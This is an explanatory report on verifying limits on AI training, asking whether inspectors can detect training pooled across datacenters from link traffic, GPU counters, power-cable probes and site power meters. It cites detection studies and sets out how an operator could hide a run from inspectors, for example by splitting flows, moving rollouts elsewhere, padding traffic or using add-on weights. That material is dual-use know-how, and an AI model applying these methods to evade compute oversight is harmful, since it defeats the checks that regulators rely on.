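The layout of traffic among several sites may reveal more. Decoupled DiLoCo sends all updates through one central synchronizer, so its traffic forms a star. Fressancourt and colleagues also list the star among the possible layouts for distributed training, and note that traffic tends to concentrate at machines that combine results. Their paper is a draft problem statement for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and contains no measurements between sites. They last revised it in April 2025, and it expired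 that October.

In Google's 12-billion-parameter run, the four regions had one, two, two and three groups of chips. If the synchronizer was in the region with three, and each group sent its own updates, the links to the other regions would carry traffic in the proportions 1:2:2. Such small whole-number ratios would be unusual in ordinary cloud traffic. But an operator could average the updates within each region first, which would make traffic on the three links equal. It could also assign different fragments to synchronizers in different regions, so that the traffic would form a mesh instead of a star.

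Stars are also common without pooled training. A site that sends finished models to ten serving sites and a site that collects backups are each the center of one. The direction of traffic helps distinguish these from pooled training, because models flow outwards and backups flow inwards, while a synchronizer both receives and returns data. With only two sites, the star is a single link, so the inspector learns nothing from its shape.

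The table compares the four features. Only one entry is based on measurements, which were taken inside datacenters. The others are inferred from how the systems work. They all assume that the operator does not try to disguise its traffic.

| Feature | Synchronization | KV cache | Replication | Model distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume by direction | Inferred: equal between two sites, one-way on each link of a larger ring | Inferred: almost all from prefill to decode | Inferred: one-way, unless sites back each other up | Inferred: one-way, towards the serving sites |
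| Size of each transfer | Inferred: fixed by the model, the precision and the number of fragments | Inferred: varies with the length of the prompt | Inferred: varies with new data, but checkpoints of one model are equal | Inferred: fixed by the model and the precision |
| Partners before the tunnel | Measured inside datacenters: a few fixed partners per GPU | Inferred: can change with each request | Inferred: the same storage servers for years | Inferred: a storage server and many serving machines |
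| Shape across several sites | Inferred: star, ring or mesh | Inferred: from prefill sites to decode sites | Inferred: pairs, or many sites to one | Inferred: star, outwards only |

### When one transfer takes many paths

All of these features depend on an inspector seeing the whole transfer, but networks for AI training increasingly split transfers up. OpenAI and Microsoft use MRC, the protocol that Araujo and colleagues describe, in their largest training clusters. MRC sends successive packets of a single connection along different routes, typically 128 to 256, spread evenly over four or eight parallel networks. The companies also use an extension of the routing scheme between clusters, though those clusters are not necessarily at distant sites.

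Routers generally count packets as one flow if they have the same addresses, ports and protocol. MRC writes part of the route number into the source port, so a router could log one connection as more than a hundred flows. With the fixed routes that the two companies use, the outer destination address also changes with the route, and the receiving network card's address appears only in an inner header. An inspector who knows the scheme can combine the records for each connection, provided the router reads the inner header. To an inspector who doesn't know it, a few large flows between fixed partners would look like many smaller flows to different destinations.

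A tap has a similar problem. If the operator spreads a 1.342-terabyte exchange evenly over 16 fibers and the inspector taps one, the tap records 84 gigabytes. At 2 bytes per value, that suggests a model of 42 billion parameters instead of 671 billion. The inspector would have to be told how many fibers share the load, or tap them all.

The slice should still repeat from one exchange to the next. *FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) uses this regularity to find faulty equipment. In each training step the same machines exchange the same amounts of data, so each switch port should receive the same volume every time. If a pair of machines sends d bytes over s routes and f of those routes have failed, each remaining route carries d/(s − f) bytes. With one of the 16 fibers out of service, the slice in the example would grow from 84 to 89 gigabytes and stay there. In a simulated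 network with 32 switches at its edge, the method detected faults that affected as little as 1 percent of a link's traffic.

FlowPulse gets this precision by marking the packets of one exchange with a label that includes the step number and giving them priority over other traffic. Krebs and colleagues do this because other traffic changes how the switches spread the packets. An inspector of a link between sites could ask for such labels, but the operator would have to add them, and an operator hiding a run could leave them off.

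Operators can also keep each flow on one route. *Scaling Routers with In-Package Optics and High-Bandwidth Memories* (2026) simulates training traffic between datacenters and compares three ways of dividing it among the wavelengths of light in the fiber. One uses a hash, a fixed scrambling function, to assign each GPU's flow to a wavelength. A tap then records the complete flow if it is on that wavelength and none of it otherwise. If a site first combines its updates and sends them in four flows hashed across 16 wavelengths, an inspector who monitors a single wavelength has a 77 percent chance of seeing none of the run's traffic.

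## Transfers that are partly training

An inspector with a tap on every fiber and complete flow records could still be unsure whether a transfer is part of distributed training. For example, one site may send its newest weights to another, where chips use them to attempt practice tasks and send the attempts back as training data. Only the first site updates the model, but chips at both sites are used to improve it. The definition "training one model at two or more sites at once" is too loose to settle such cases.

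### A definition to test

A stricter version has three conditions, and a run has to meet all of them to count as pooled training:

1. Accelerators at two or more sites compute gradients.
2. The operator combines these gradients, or the weight changes that result from them, into one model.
3. The sites do this at the same time, for longer than some minimum, such as 24 hours in total.

Storage and ordinary inference fall outside this definition because they involve no gradients. Two separate runs that share a link also fall outside it, because the operator never combines their results. The minimum time excludes a handover in which both sites run for an hour while engineers check the copy.

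Link traffic mainly helps show whether sites combine their results, since the results have to travel between them. An inspector needs other evidence to learn whether the chips at a site compute gradients at all. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this would be hard to determine from power consumption if a government is trying to hide something, but more feasible with temporary access to the operator's code.

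A limit on site size restricts how much computing power one model can get at a time. Scher and Thiergart discuss a related aim, keeping the total computation behind a model below an agreed threshold. They concentrate on pre-training, where gradients account for nearly all the work, so a rule could count either gradients or computing power with little difference in the result. They add that agreements may later have to cover inference and post-training (everything after the long first phase). In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, most of the work can be something other than computing gradients.

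### Reinforcement learning with answers generated elsewhere

In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at tasks, called rollouts, by ordinary inference. The trainer then adjusts the weights according to the rollouts' scores. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo-DCR*, put rollouts at more than 70 percent of the elapsed time when tasks take several rounds of tool use. Generating rollouts suits different hardware from training, so operators often run it on separate clusters, which can be in other regions. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a design with one central trainer and rollouts spread over several cloud providers or regions.

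The rollout sites need new weights after each update, and sending a full copy of a large model is slow. Jiang and colleagues took 87.5 minutes to move a trillion-parameter model between two Amazon cloud regions, with no server exceeding 5 Gbps. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites an earlier run across several locations in which sending a 32-billion-parameter model took an average of 14 minutes per round.

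Most of that data is redundant. Operators usually store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that registers a change only if it exceeds about 1/256 of the weight's size. Large updates make reinforcement learning unstable, so trainers use very small ones. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its stored value changes, but a typical update is 0.000003. The trainer also keeps a more precise copy, in which small updates add up until they are large enough to change the BF16 value. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of the stored values stay the same from one step to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 98 percent were unchanged in models of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

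The trainer can therefore send only the changed values and their positions, and the receiver still gets exactly the right weights. Hu and colleagues made the transfer 60 to 101 times smaller this way. For a 120-billion-parameter model, Jiang and colleagues replaced a 247-gigabyte copy that took 750 seconds with updates of 5.8 to 9.4 gigabytes that took 23 to 50 seconds. In those tests they deliberately changed 3 or 5 percent of the values, more than the 2 percent or less they measured in real training.

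Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has used the method in production. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model of 1.04 trillion parameters and uploading the weight changes to a shared Amazon storage bucket after every step. Each upload was "a handful of gigabytes". Cursor's partner Fireworks, which runs models for other companies, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. Each cluster fetched the changes from the bucket and rebuilt the weights, without a direct connection to the training cluster.

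Fireworks' own figures are somewhat higher. Its *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives an average update of about 22 gigabytes for a 1.1-terabyte model. In posts that PulseAugur reproduces, Fireworks describes sending a terabyte of weights to four clusters every 5 to 10 minutes. Compression cuts the volume by a factor of about 20, and delivery takes less than a minute.

At 50 gigabytes every 5 to 10 minutes, a link to one of those clusters would carry 0.7 to 1.3 Gbps on average, at most an eighth of the 10.7 Gbps that two sites need for low-communication pre-training of the 671-billion-parameter model at H = 100. But an operator with a fast link may not bother to compress. In Jiang and colleagues' set-up, with 32 training GPUs, sending the full model became quicker than working out the changes once the connection exceeded about 200 Gbps. Inside a single cluster, *fabric-lib* (Licker,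 Hu and colleagues, 2026) delivered a full trillion-parameter model in 1.3 seconds. Full copies between sites every 5 to 10 minutes would average 13 to 27 Gbps, more than the low-communication run needs.

### How this differs from releasing a model

According to Fireworks, a customer of its rollout service trains a model, puts the new weights in shared storage and signals that they are ready. Fireworks then loads the weights on its machines, and the customer keeps requesting answers through a standard interface. An ordinary release works almost the same way, except that the requests come from users and the answers don't have to feed into the next version.

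The best clue is how often weights are sent. A company may release a model every few weeks or months, while a rollout site receives new weights every few minutes or hours. The sizes also differ, because a release is a complete copy and most rollout updates are a small fraction of one. Fireworks' *Why Building Mega Clusters Is Wrong* gives an example with a full copy every 25 steps and updates of 3 to 5 percent in between. Fireworks' claim that compression saves 94 percent over 50 steps fits such a schedule, since two full copies and 48 updates of 2 percent add up to about three full copies instead of 50. An inspector with flow records could probably recognise a one-terabyte transfer followed by 24 much smaller ones, repeated for weeks.

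The direction of traffic is a less dependable sign. Hu and colleagues expect the returning rollouts to take up much less bandwidth than the weights, and for plain text they are surely right. Jiang and colleagues used batches of 512 answers in one test. At 100,000 tokens per answer and 2 bytes per token, such a batch would take up 0.1 gigabytes. But Cursor's model is a mixture of experts, which picks a few groups of weights ("experts") for each token in each mixture-of-experts layer, and the trainer has to repeat the same choices. The rollout site therefore also sends back a list of the experts it used. With 60 of these layers, 8 experts in each and 2 bytes per choice, the list takes up 960 bytes per token, or 49 gigabytes for the same batch before compression. The return traffic would then match a 50-gigabyte update, and the link would look as balanced as one that carries synchronization.

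Shared storage and shared chips make the comparison harder. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* describes a trainer that uploads its weights as soon as a step ends, while the inference machines download them on their own schedule. Flow records would show uploads to a storage service and later downloads from it, as they would for a backup or a release. Fireworks states that Cursor's rollouts and customers' requests ran on the same pool of GPUs, so knowing which machines received the weights wouldn't reveal what the weights were for. Cursor trained the model, Fireworks generated the rollouts and Amazon provided the storage, so an inspector who monitored only the links between one company's own sites could miss the arrangement altogether.

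In another of Cursor's projects, releases and training are the same process. The company turns real users' conversations into scores, trains on them, and produces a new checkpoint every five hours. Users' conversations with each release then supply the training data for the next. According to a summary on daily.dev, the process draws on billions of tokens. A billion tokens of text is 2 gigabytes, and sending a full trillion-parameter copy to a serving site every five hours would average about 0.5 Gbps. Better measurements couldn't separate the training traffic from the release traffic, because every transfer is part of both.

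Generating rollouts at other sites can largely get around a limit on site size. Jiang and colleagues cite figures showing that rollouts for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, took 12,202 seconds, or 87 percent of each step. If the same chips normally alternate between rollouts and training, an operator could instead fill one site with training and move the rollouts elsewhere. Up to 7.7 times as many chips as the limit allows could then work on one model. A faster rollout system cut rollout time to 8,267 seconds, which lowers the factor to about 5.5. Both factors are probably too high, since some chips sit idle while the slowest answers finish.

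Under the three conditions above, none of this is pooled training, because only one site computes gradients. Rule-makers could widen the rule to cover any computation that feeds a weight update. One reason to do so is that post-training can improve a model a great deal. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, against 36.0 for the model Cursor started from, although some of the gain came from further pre-training. But a wider rule would reach every company that trains on its customers' conversations, and so restrict the commercial inference that a use-based rule is supposed to leave alone. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say bandwidth limits may fail to stop reinforcement learning, and they want researchers to find out how much capability an operator could gain that way. That question matters for how strict the rule should be, but it can't be answered from traffic records.

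The definition does cover reinforcement learning when trainers at two sites each compute gradients and combine the results. Miahi and Belilovsky tested a version in which each trainer works alone for several steps before an exchange. It then sends only the changes large enough to alter a BF16 weight and saves the rest for the next exchange. For a 7-billion-parameter model with eight local steps, each exchange was 1.77 gigabytes, compared with 30.5 for DiLoCo. The method performed as well as DiLoCo across four models.

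In this case the rule is clear, but the inspector lacks evidence. A step of Kimi K2's training lasted about 14,000 seconds, far longer than the 10 seconds assumed for pre-training. At that pace, two trainers could exchange gradients for a trillion parameters at every step using only 1.1 Gbps on average. Conventional pre-training of the smaller 671-billion-parameter model needs about a thousand times as much bandwidth.

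### Synthetic data

One site can also generate text with a trained model, and another site can train a new model on it. Fifteen trillion tokens at 2 bytes each come to 30 terabytes, which a 400 Gbps link carries in ten minutes. The data goes one way because no weights need to come back, and the transfer looks like any other dataset copy.

The definition of distributed training excludes a site that writes text for a model being trained elsewhere, since that site computes no gradients. Its chips contribute to the new model, and an operator could use them to put more computing power into it than one site can supply. But the chips could have written the same text a year earlier, before the training run existed. A rule against this arrangement would have to restrict datasets by where they came from.

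The line between synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning is also blurry. If an earlier version of the model in training writes the text, the operator can replace it with a newer one once a year, once a week, every five hours or after every step. At some frequency, making a dataset becomes part of the training run, and the people who write the rule would have to choose that frequency.

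### Add-on weights

Many companies adapt a finished model to a task by training a small set of extra weights. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged. It adds the product of two thin tables, d × r and r × d, to a d × d table of weights, so training adjusts 2dr numbers instead of d². With d = 16,384 and r = 16, that is 1/512 as many. If the 671-billion-parameter model consisted entirely of such tables, the extra weights would total 1.3 billion numbers, and two sites could synchronize them at every 10-second step with 2.1 Gbps.

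Two sites that train the same add-on together meet all three conditions, but they seldom evade anything, because a run this small usually fits in one site. The definition is therefore too broad here unless the rule also sets a minimum amount of computation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list LoRA as another possible gap in bandwidth limits and suggest investigating whether operators could use it for pre-training. If they could, large LoRA runs would evade the limit and be hard to detect by traffic volume.

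### Copies and moves

Copying checkpoints to a second site for safety doesn't evade a limit on site size, since only one site computes. The traffic flows one way unless the first site loses its own copy. The size of the transfer is also a clue, because a checkpoint from which a run can restart is about three times as large as the weights alone. A site that serves the model, generates rollouts or runs tests needs only the weights. For the 671-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per value, a transfer of 4 terabytes suggests a backup or a move, while 1.3 terabytes suggests that the other site will use the weights. To use this clue, the inspector must know how large the model is and its number format. Even then, the inspector can't tell from the link whether the second site starts training from the backup.

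The definition also permits moving a run from one site to another, as long as the first site stops. Sending the 4 terabytes at 400 Gbps takes about 80 seconds. An operator might move a run twice a day to follow cheap electricity, which would make the daily totals in the two directions equal, as they are for synchronization. The inspector could tell the two apart from hourly records, because the copies leave at different times of day, while synchronizing sites send to each other at the same time. The inspector would have to look at the first site's chips to confirm that it had stopped.

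If the rule limits total computation rather than the size of a site, an operator gains nothing by moving a run, because the work at both sites counts towards the same total. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check that total. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector verifies parts of it, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

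### Merging models

Two sites could start from the same weights, train for months on different data and average the results once at the end, which is in effect DiLoCo with a single exchange. Both sites compute gradients for what becomes one model, so the definition covers this case and the operator evades the limit.

A single merge probably would not produce a good model. In a 100-day run with 10-second steps, each site would take 864,000 steps before merging, while the original DiLoCo experiments tested at most 2,000 steps between merges. Copies that train separately for so long may drift so far apart that their average is worse than either copy. Weekly merges would be somewhat safer, but the interval would still be far longer than any those experiments tested. For the 671-billion-parameter model, weekly merges would send 1.3 terabytes each way per week, which would take 27 seconds on a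 400 Gbps link. An inspector would probably mistake that traffic for two sites backing each other up.

With a single merge, the operator also doesn't break the rule until both sites have finished computing. Before the merge, it has two separate runs, each within the limit. It may not need the link, because 1.3 terabytes fits on one ordinary hard drive.

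## False alarms, missed cases and deliberate disguise

An inspector deciding which links carry pooled training can flag an ordinary link (a false alarm) or mistake a pooled run for ordinary traffic (a missed case). A test's detection rate is the share of pooled runs it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary links it flags. Nobody seems to have published either rate for links between AI sites, so any estimate has to start from assumed figures.

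### One pooled run among a thousand links

Suppose an inspector monitors 1,000 links, and one of them carries pooled training. The test catches 99 percent of pooled runs and flags 1 percent of ordinary links. Those rates are generous, since even LLMPrism's near-perfect results came from a platform with no inference or storage traffic to reject. The inspector will almost certainly flag the guilty link, along with about ten of the other 999. The chance that a flagged link really carries pooled training is

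P = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and b is the base rate, meaning the share of all links that carry pooled training. With d = 0.99, f = 0.01 and b = 0.001, P is 9 percent.

When violations are rare, the usefulness of an alarm depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Even if the test caught every pooled run, P, the probability that an alarm is real, would still be 9 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise P to 50 percent.

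Repeating the test would remove few of the ten false alarms, because most would come from the same links each time. Two sites that store each other's checkpoints on the hour, for example, will look like pooled training this month and next month too. If errors were independent, an inspector who acted only after two alarms in a row would face 0.1 false alarms instead of ten and would still catch 98 percent of pooled runs. The inspector could clear the recurring links once and ignore them afterwards, but then an operator could start a pooled run on one of them undetected.

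Missed cases are harder to count, because nobody follows up a link that raised no alarm. A run can also escape because its links aren't among the thousand. Rahman simulated training on 34 groups of chips, each group no more powerful than 16 H100s, joined by 100-megabit internet connections. The simulated run reached 10^25 operations on hardware costing about $31 million, though it wasted much of that computation compared with a run in one place. His simulator extrapolates from experiments with smaller models and fewer groups, so the cost is uncertain. A regime that monitors fiber between large, registered sites would miss such a run.

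### Following up an alarm

There seems to be no published estimate of the cost of inspecting a pair of sites. If two inspectors spend a working week at each end of a link, the inspection takes 20 person-days. Eleven alarms, ten of them false, would then take 220 person-days, 200 of them spent on operators who did nothing wrong. Those operators would also have to admit inspectors to buildings that hold customers' data and unreleased models, which may matter more than the inspectors' time.

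Auditors could do some follow-up without a site visit. Cankaya and colleagues designed their recording device to let an auditor who doubts a transfer demand the data behind it later. The device stores hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data changes, so the operator can't hand over a harmless file instead. A separate facility then checks the data while keeping it confidential. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months.

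The operator can answer such a demand only if it has kept the data or can recreate it. Keeping it all is difficult because a link running at 10 Tbps carries 108 petabytes a day. Baker and colleagues describe the same problem for taps on the traffic between chips. Storing everything from one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so they expect to need random sampling, real-time processing, or both.

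Sampling can be effective even when a pooled run makes up little of the traffic. If the run's share is p, the chance that n randomly chosen pieces include at least one from the run is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A low-communication run that sends 10.7 Gbps over a 10 Tbps link accounts for 0.107 percent of the traffic. About 2,800 pieces, totaling less than 3 gigabytes at a megabyte each, would give a 95 percent chance of including part of it.

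Recognising that part is harder, because a fragment of weights could also come from a backup. Baker and colleagues suggest using the operator's declared code to work out what its data should contain, then comparing that with the samples. For pooled training, the inspector would have to examine the computation as well as the transfer, to check whether the receiving site averaged the weights into its own copy.

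### The traffic nobody can account for

An inspector could instead ask the operator to explain its traffic. The operator lists its backups, cache transfers and model releases, and the inspector confirms as many as possible. If the remaining traffic is too little for any pooled training run, the link is not carrying one.

Suppose the operator can account for 99 percent of the traffic on a 10 Tbps link, leaving 100 Gbps unexplained. By the rate formula, a site training the 671-billion-parameter model with 10-second steps and H = 100 sends 10.7 Gbps at 16 bits per value, or 2.7 Gbps at 4 bits. The unexplained traffic is about 9 times the first rate and 37 times the second. The table gives the same comparison for other runs and the largest unexplained remainder that would rule out each one.

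| Run | One-way rate | How many times it fits into 100 Gbps | Remainder needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671 billion parameters, H = 100, 16-bit values | 10.7 Gbps | 9 | Below 0.11% |
| 671 billion parameters, H = 100, 4-bit values | 2.7 Gbps | 37 | Below 0.03% |
| 5 trillion parameters, H = 100, 16-bit values | 80 Gbps | 1.25 | Below 0.8% |
| 5 trillion parameters, H = 100, 4-bit values | 20 Gbps | 5 | Below 0.2% |
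| 671 billion parameters, every step, 4-bit values | 268 Gbps | Does not fit | Below 2.7% |

An operator that sent 4-bit values could even synchronize the 671-billion-parameter model every third step and stay within the 1 percent. The accounts would have to cover all but about one part in 900 of the traffic to exclude the run in the first row, and all but one part in 3,700 to exclude the run in the second. Ordinary bookkeeping is unlikely to be that exact. Addressing and control data take up 40 bytes of a typical 1,500-byte packet, or 2.7 percent, so an inspector who compares file sizes with bytes on the wire has to correct for such overhead very precisely.

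The same percentage of unexplained activity can hide far more computing power when an inspector counts bytes than when the inspector counts chip-hours. If two sites have 100,000 accelerators each and the operator can't explain 1 percent of their chip-hours, a hidden run can use the equivalent of at most 2,000 accelerators. But 1 percent of the traffic can synchronize all 200,000, because the volume of synchronization traffic doesn't grow with the number of chips. This hundredfold difference favors the approach that Scher and Thiergart describe, in which the operator has to explain its chip-hours.

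### When the operator disguises its traffic

An operator that wants to hide its training can pad its traffic, spread it over time and across routes, or mix it with other transfers. Each of these methods uses bandwidth, and protocols that pad a link to a constant rate use all of the link's bandwidth. However, the chips keep training at full speed, and an operator with spare fiber between its sites may lose very little. Rahman judges that evaders appear to have the advantage when others try to detect distributed training from encrypted traffic, though he also calls for more research.

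No published study seems to have tested whether disguised training can be detected on links between sites. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that tried to detect it from chip behavior. They show how much less reliable a detector can become when someone adapts to evade it, and they suggest what else an inspector could measure when the link traffic is ambiguous.

### Reading the chips' own counters

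Nvidia's GPUs continuously report their utilization, memory use, power draw, temperature and data exchange with the rest of the computer. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. They made 1,404 runs, 421 of them disguised training, and gave a classifier 30-second segments of the recordings.

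The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It caught 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. The paper also reports a precision (the share of alarms that were correct) of 97.4 percent, but more than 60 percent of the test runs were training. If only one run in a thousand were training, the same error rates would produce about 31 false alarms for each true one, and precision would fall to 3 percent.

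The two researchers then took turns as evader and inspector for five rounds. In each round they invented new disguises, tested the current classifier on them, and retrained it with the new examples. They tried 20 families of disguise in all. A classifier trained only on undisguised work caught from none to all of the disguised runs, depending on the family. After retraining on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught that disguise every time.

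A real inspection falls between these extremes, because the inspector knows some disguises but not the one in use. To imitate that situation, the researchers left one family at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on it. The classifier caught 92.2 percent on average. It did worst in the final round, in which the evader knew exactly how the previous classifier worked, catching 87 percent of one family and 43 percent of the other. The second family trained only a small set of add-on weights and hid the training among inference. Rahman and Tajdari compare this round to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier, but an inspector's methods may well become known even without theft over the years an agreement lasts.

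Disguises that spread training over several GPUs were much less effective. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of them even when it had never trained on that family of disguises, apparently because GPUs working together also have to exchange data in recognisable ways. This is encouraging for monitoring large sites, but the largest machine tested had eight GPUs.

All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the counters. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that current GPUs cannot record their use in a tamper-evident way, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters. An operator hiding a pooled run controls every host computer at both sites. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and make their result conditional on new hardware that protects the readings.

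Monfared and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on trustworthy counters. An inspector sends the GPU a fresh computing puzzle at regular intervals and times the answers. A chip that is busy with other work will answer late, and the puzzle is too large for a weaker machine to solve in time. The inspector can use late answers to challenge an operator's claim that its chips are idle. But the method can't distinguish training from serving customers, because both keep a chip equally busy.

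### A probe on the power cable

An inspector can also measure from outside the chip, with an instrument that the operator doesn't control. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second, in five-second traces. Of their 1,610 traces, 930 showed genuine work: 17 language models during inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 programs that had nothing to do with AI. The other 680 showed training that they had disguised as inference in four ways.

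On the genuine traces, the detector separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including for language models it had not trained on. It recognizes training by the optimizer update, a phase at the end of a training step when the chip changes the weights. Inference has no such phase. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip draws less power than in the rest of the step.

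As in the telemetry study, Gargiulo and Kulp trained the detector on three disguises and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99 percent of the runs for three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent for the other, which again relied on a small set of add-on weights and decoy inference. They then added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update, which raised the detection rate for that disguise to at least 98 percent. The rule caused no extra false alarms on the genuine recordings, but only because they set its threshold on those same recordings.

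The test was also simpler than monitoring a commercial site would be. Its inference traces cover only prompt processing, not answer generation. It used one probe on one chip, and a real inspector would have to attach probes inside the operator's servers and keep them secure.

The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent for the four models whose slowdowns the paper lists. Two pooled sites of equal size would do the work of 1.4 sites after a 28 percent loss. After a 69 percent loss they would do the work of 0.6, and the operator would be better off training openly at one permitted site. By contrast, an operator who disguises traffic on a link gives up bandwidth but no computing power.

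### One meter for a whole site

A power meter where electricity enters a site would be much easier to install than probes on thousands of chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether such a meter could distinguish a site that trains from one that only runs inference. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated the power draw of both kinds of site.

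The method used by Kimpson and colleagues relies on the rhythm of ordinary training. All the chips compute together, then draw less power while they exchange gradients, and the cycle repeats about once a second in the simulation. The signal's spectrum, which shows how strong it is at each frequency, therefore has a narrow peak at that rhythm. In practice the rhythm drifts as parts overheat or slow down, so they track it with a technique from passive sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

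They cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and compute a spectrum for each. Then they look for the path through the spectra with the highest score:

V = (1/n) · max [ Σ L_j − Σ |k_j − k_{j−1}| ]

Here n is the number of pieces, and k_j is the path's position on the frequency scale in piece j. L_j measures how far the power at that position exceeds the typical level in the same piece. The second sum penalises jumps, so a training rhythm that drifts slowly keeps a high score, while random peaks from inference lower the score by forcing the path to jump.

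At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the tracker caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training from five minutes of data. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm caught 98 percent when the rhythm was steady but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, provided each averages over no more than half a second.

A test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of five-minute periods would raise about three false alarms per innocent site per day. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by combining evidence over time. For each five-minute score, they find p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated inference scores that were at least as high, and compute e = 1/(2√p). They multiply these values together and raise the alarm when the product passes 1,000. A score above all 5,000 gives e of about 35, so two in a row are enough, while a typical inference score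 gives 0.7 and lowers the product. Because e averages 1 when nobody is training, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1 percent, however long the inspector watches. For 1,000 sites, that is at most one false alarm on average. The guarantee assumes that errors in successive periods are independent, which the team warns might not hold at a real site.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight families of disguise, including changes to the timing and power profile of training steps and to the mix of work at the site. In 43 of 46 settings, the tracker detected training in at least 95 percent of five-minute periods. Only large variations in the amount of work per step hid training well. The strongest version hid 73 percent of five-minute periods and left 13 percent of runs undetected after a day. For nearly all of those runs, longer monitoring would not have helped.

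That disguise didn't slow the chips, but the model learned less from each piece of text. In a test with a 30-million-parameter model, training took 93 percent more computation to reach the same result, or 81 percent more after careful tuning. Two sites training together would then make barely more progress than one site without disguise. It is unknown whether the penalty is as large for frontier models.

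### False alarms from ordinary machines

A site meter can also misclassify other work as training. Kimpson and colleagues tested five loads that don't train a model, using three detectors with more features than the tracker alone. Every detector flagged all five loads in at least 97 percent of traces. An honest operator has no reason to run one of them, which did all the work of training and then discarded the result. But the others included a GPU's built-in power controller and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, either of which a compliant site could easily have. If one site in twenty had such a load, an inspector of 1,000 sites would flag about 50 compliant ones for that reason alone.

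Some false alarms from power monitoring would coincide with false alarms on the link. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a pool of servers that only processes prompts may have a training-like power cycle under heavy load. In the arrangement Moonshot proposes, those servers would send KV cache to another site, and KV cache is the commercial traffic whose volume is most easily confused with that of synchronization. An inspector who took the two alarms as independent confirmation would overestimate the evidence against the operator.

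The simulation's training steps are also short. Kimpson and colleagues searched for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, or steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. The 10-second steps assumed earlier for the 671-billion-parameter model would fall outside that range. The inspector can search for slower rhythms by using longer pieces of the record. For 10-second steps, pieces ten times as long would require about 50 minutes of data instead of five, which is practical for a run that lasts weeks.

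### Would power readings settle a doubtful link?

Power readings are most useful when one of the two sites has declared that it doesn't train. Suppose the link test has flagged eleven links, ten of them innocent, and every flagged link ends at a site that has declared only inference. A power test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would reduce the ten false alarms to an average of 0.1 if its errors were independent of the link test's. The inspector would still catch about 95 percent of pooled runs. Even if the errors were partly related, the inspector would have far fewer sites to visit.

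Low-communication training methods flatten traffic on the link, but they should not hide training from an inspector who can read each site's power use. Inside each site, thousands of chips still work in step and exchange gradients over the internal network, so the site's power use should rise and fall in a regular pattern. The inspector would learn from the power readings that both sites are training, and from the link that enough data passes between them to combine the results.

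Power readings help much less where both sites are allowed to train. Both sites would show a training rhythm whether they were training separate models and backing up each other's checkpoints or sharing a single run. If five of the ten false alarms came from pairs training separate models, power readings would clear the other five links, and the inspector would have to visit six pairs of sites to find one violation. The operator could admit that both sites are training and claim that the runs are separate, without needing any of the disguises described above.

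The inspector could then check whether power use at the two sites rises and falls together, as the servers' traffic bursts would in conventional pooled training. Nobody seems to have tested this with power readings, and low-communication training would defeat it, as it does the comparison of bursts. Plain DiLoCo might still cause a dip in power at both sites whenever they stop to exchange weights, but Streaming DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo remove most of that pause. The runs that are hardest to recognise from their traffic would therefore also be the hardest to distinguish from two legal runs by their power use.

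If a rule allows small training runs, a detector that finds a rhythm isn't enough to enforce it, because it doesn't measure the size of the run. A site's total energy use might set a limit on how much it could have computed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham derive such a limit in a companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), but describe it as weak against an operator who is trying to hide computation.

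### One GPU or a hundred thousand

Training should be easier to recognise at a large site than on a single GPU. When N chips work in step, their power swings add up in proportion to N, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel and grow only with the square root of N. At 100,000 chips, the training rhythm would be 100,000 times as strong as on one chip, but the combined fluctuation from the chips' separate power controllers would be only about 316 times as large.

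On one Nvidia A100, which had no other chips to exchange gradients with, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power by about 0.4 percent. Their simulation of a large site assumes a power drop of about 30 percent during synchronization, based on published measurements. The tracker detected the main run every time, even when that run's share of the simulated AI power fell to a fifth.

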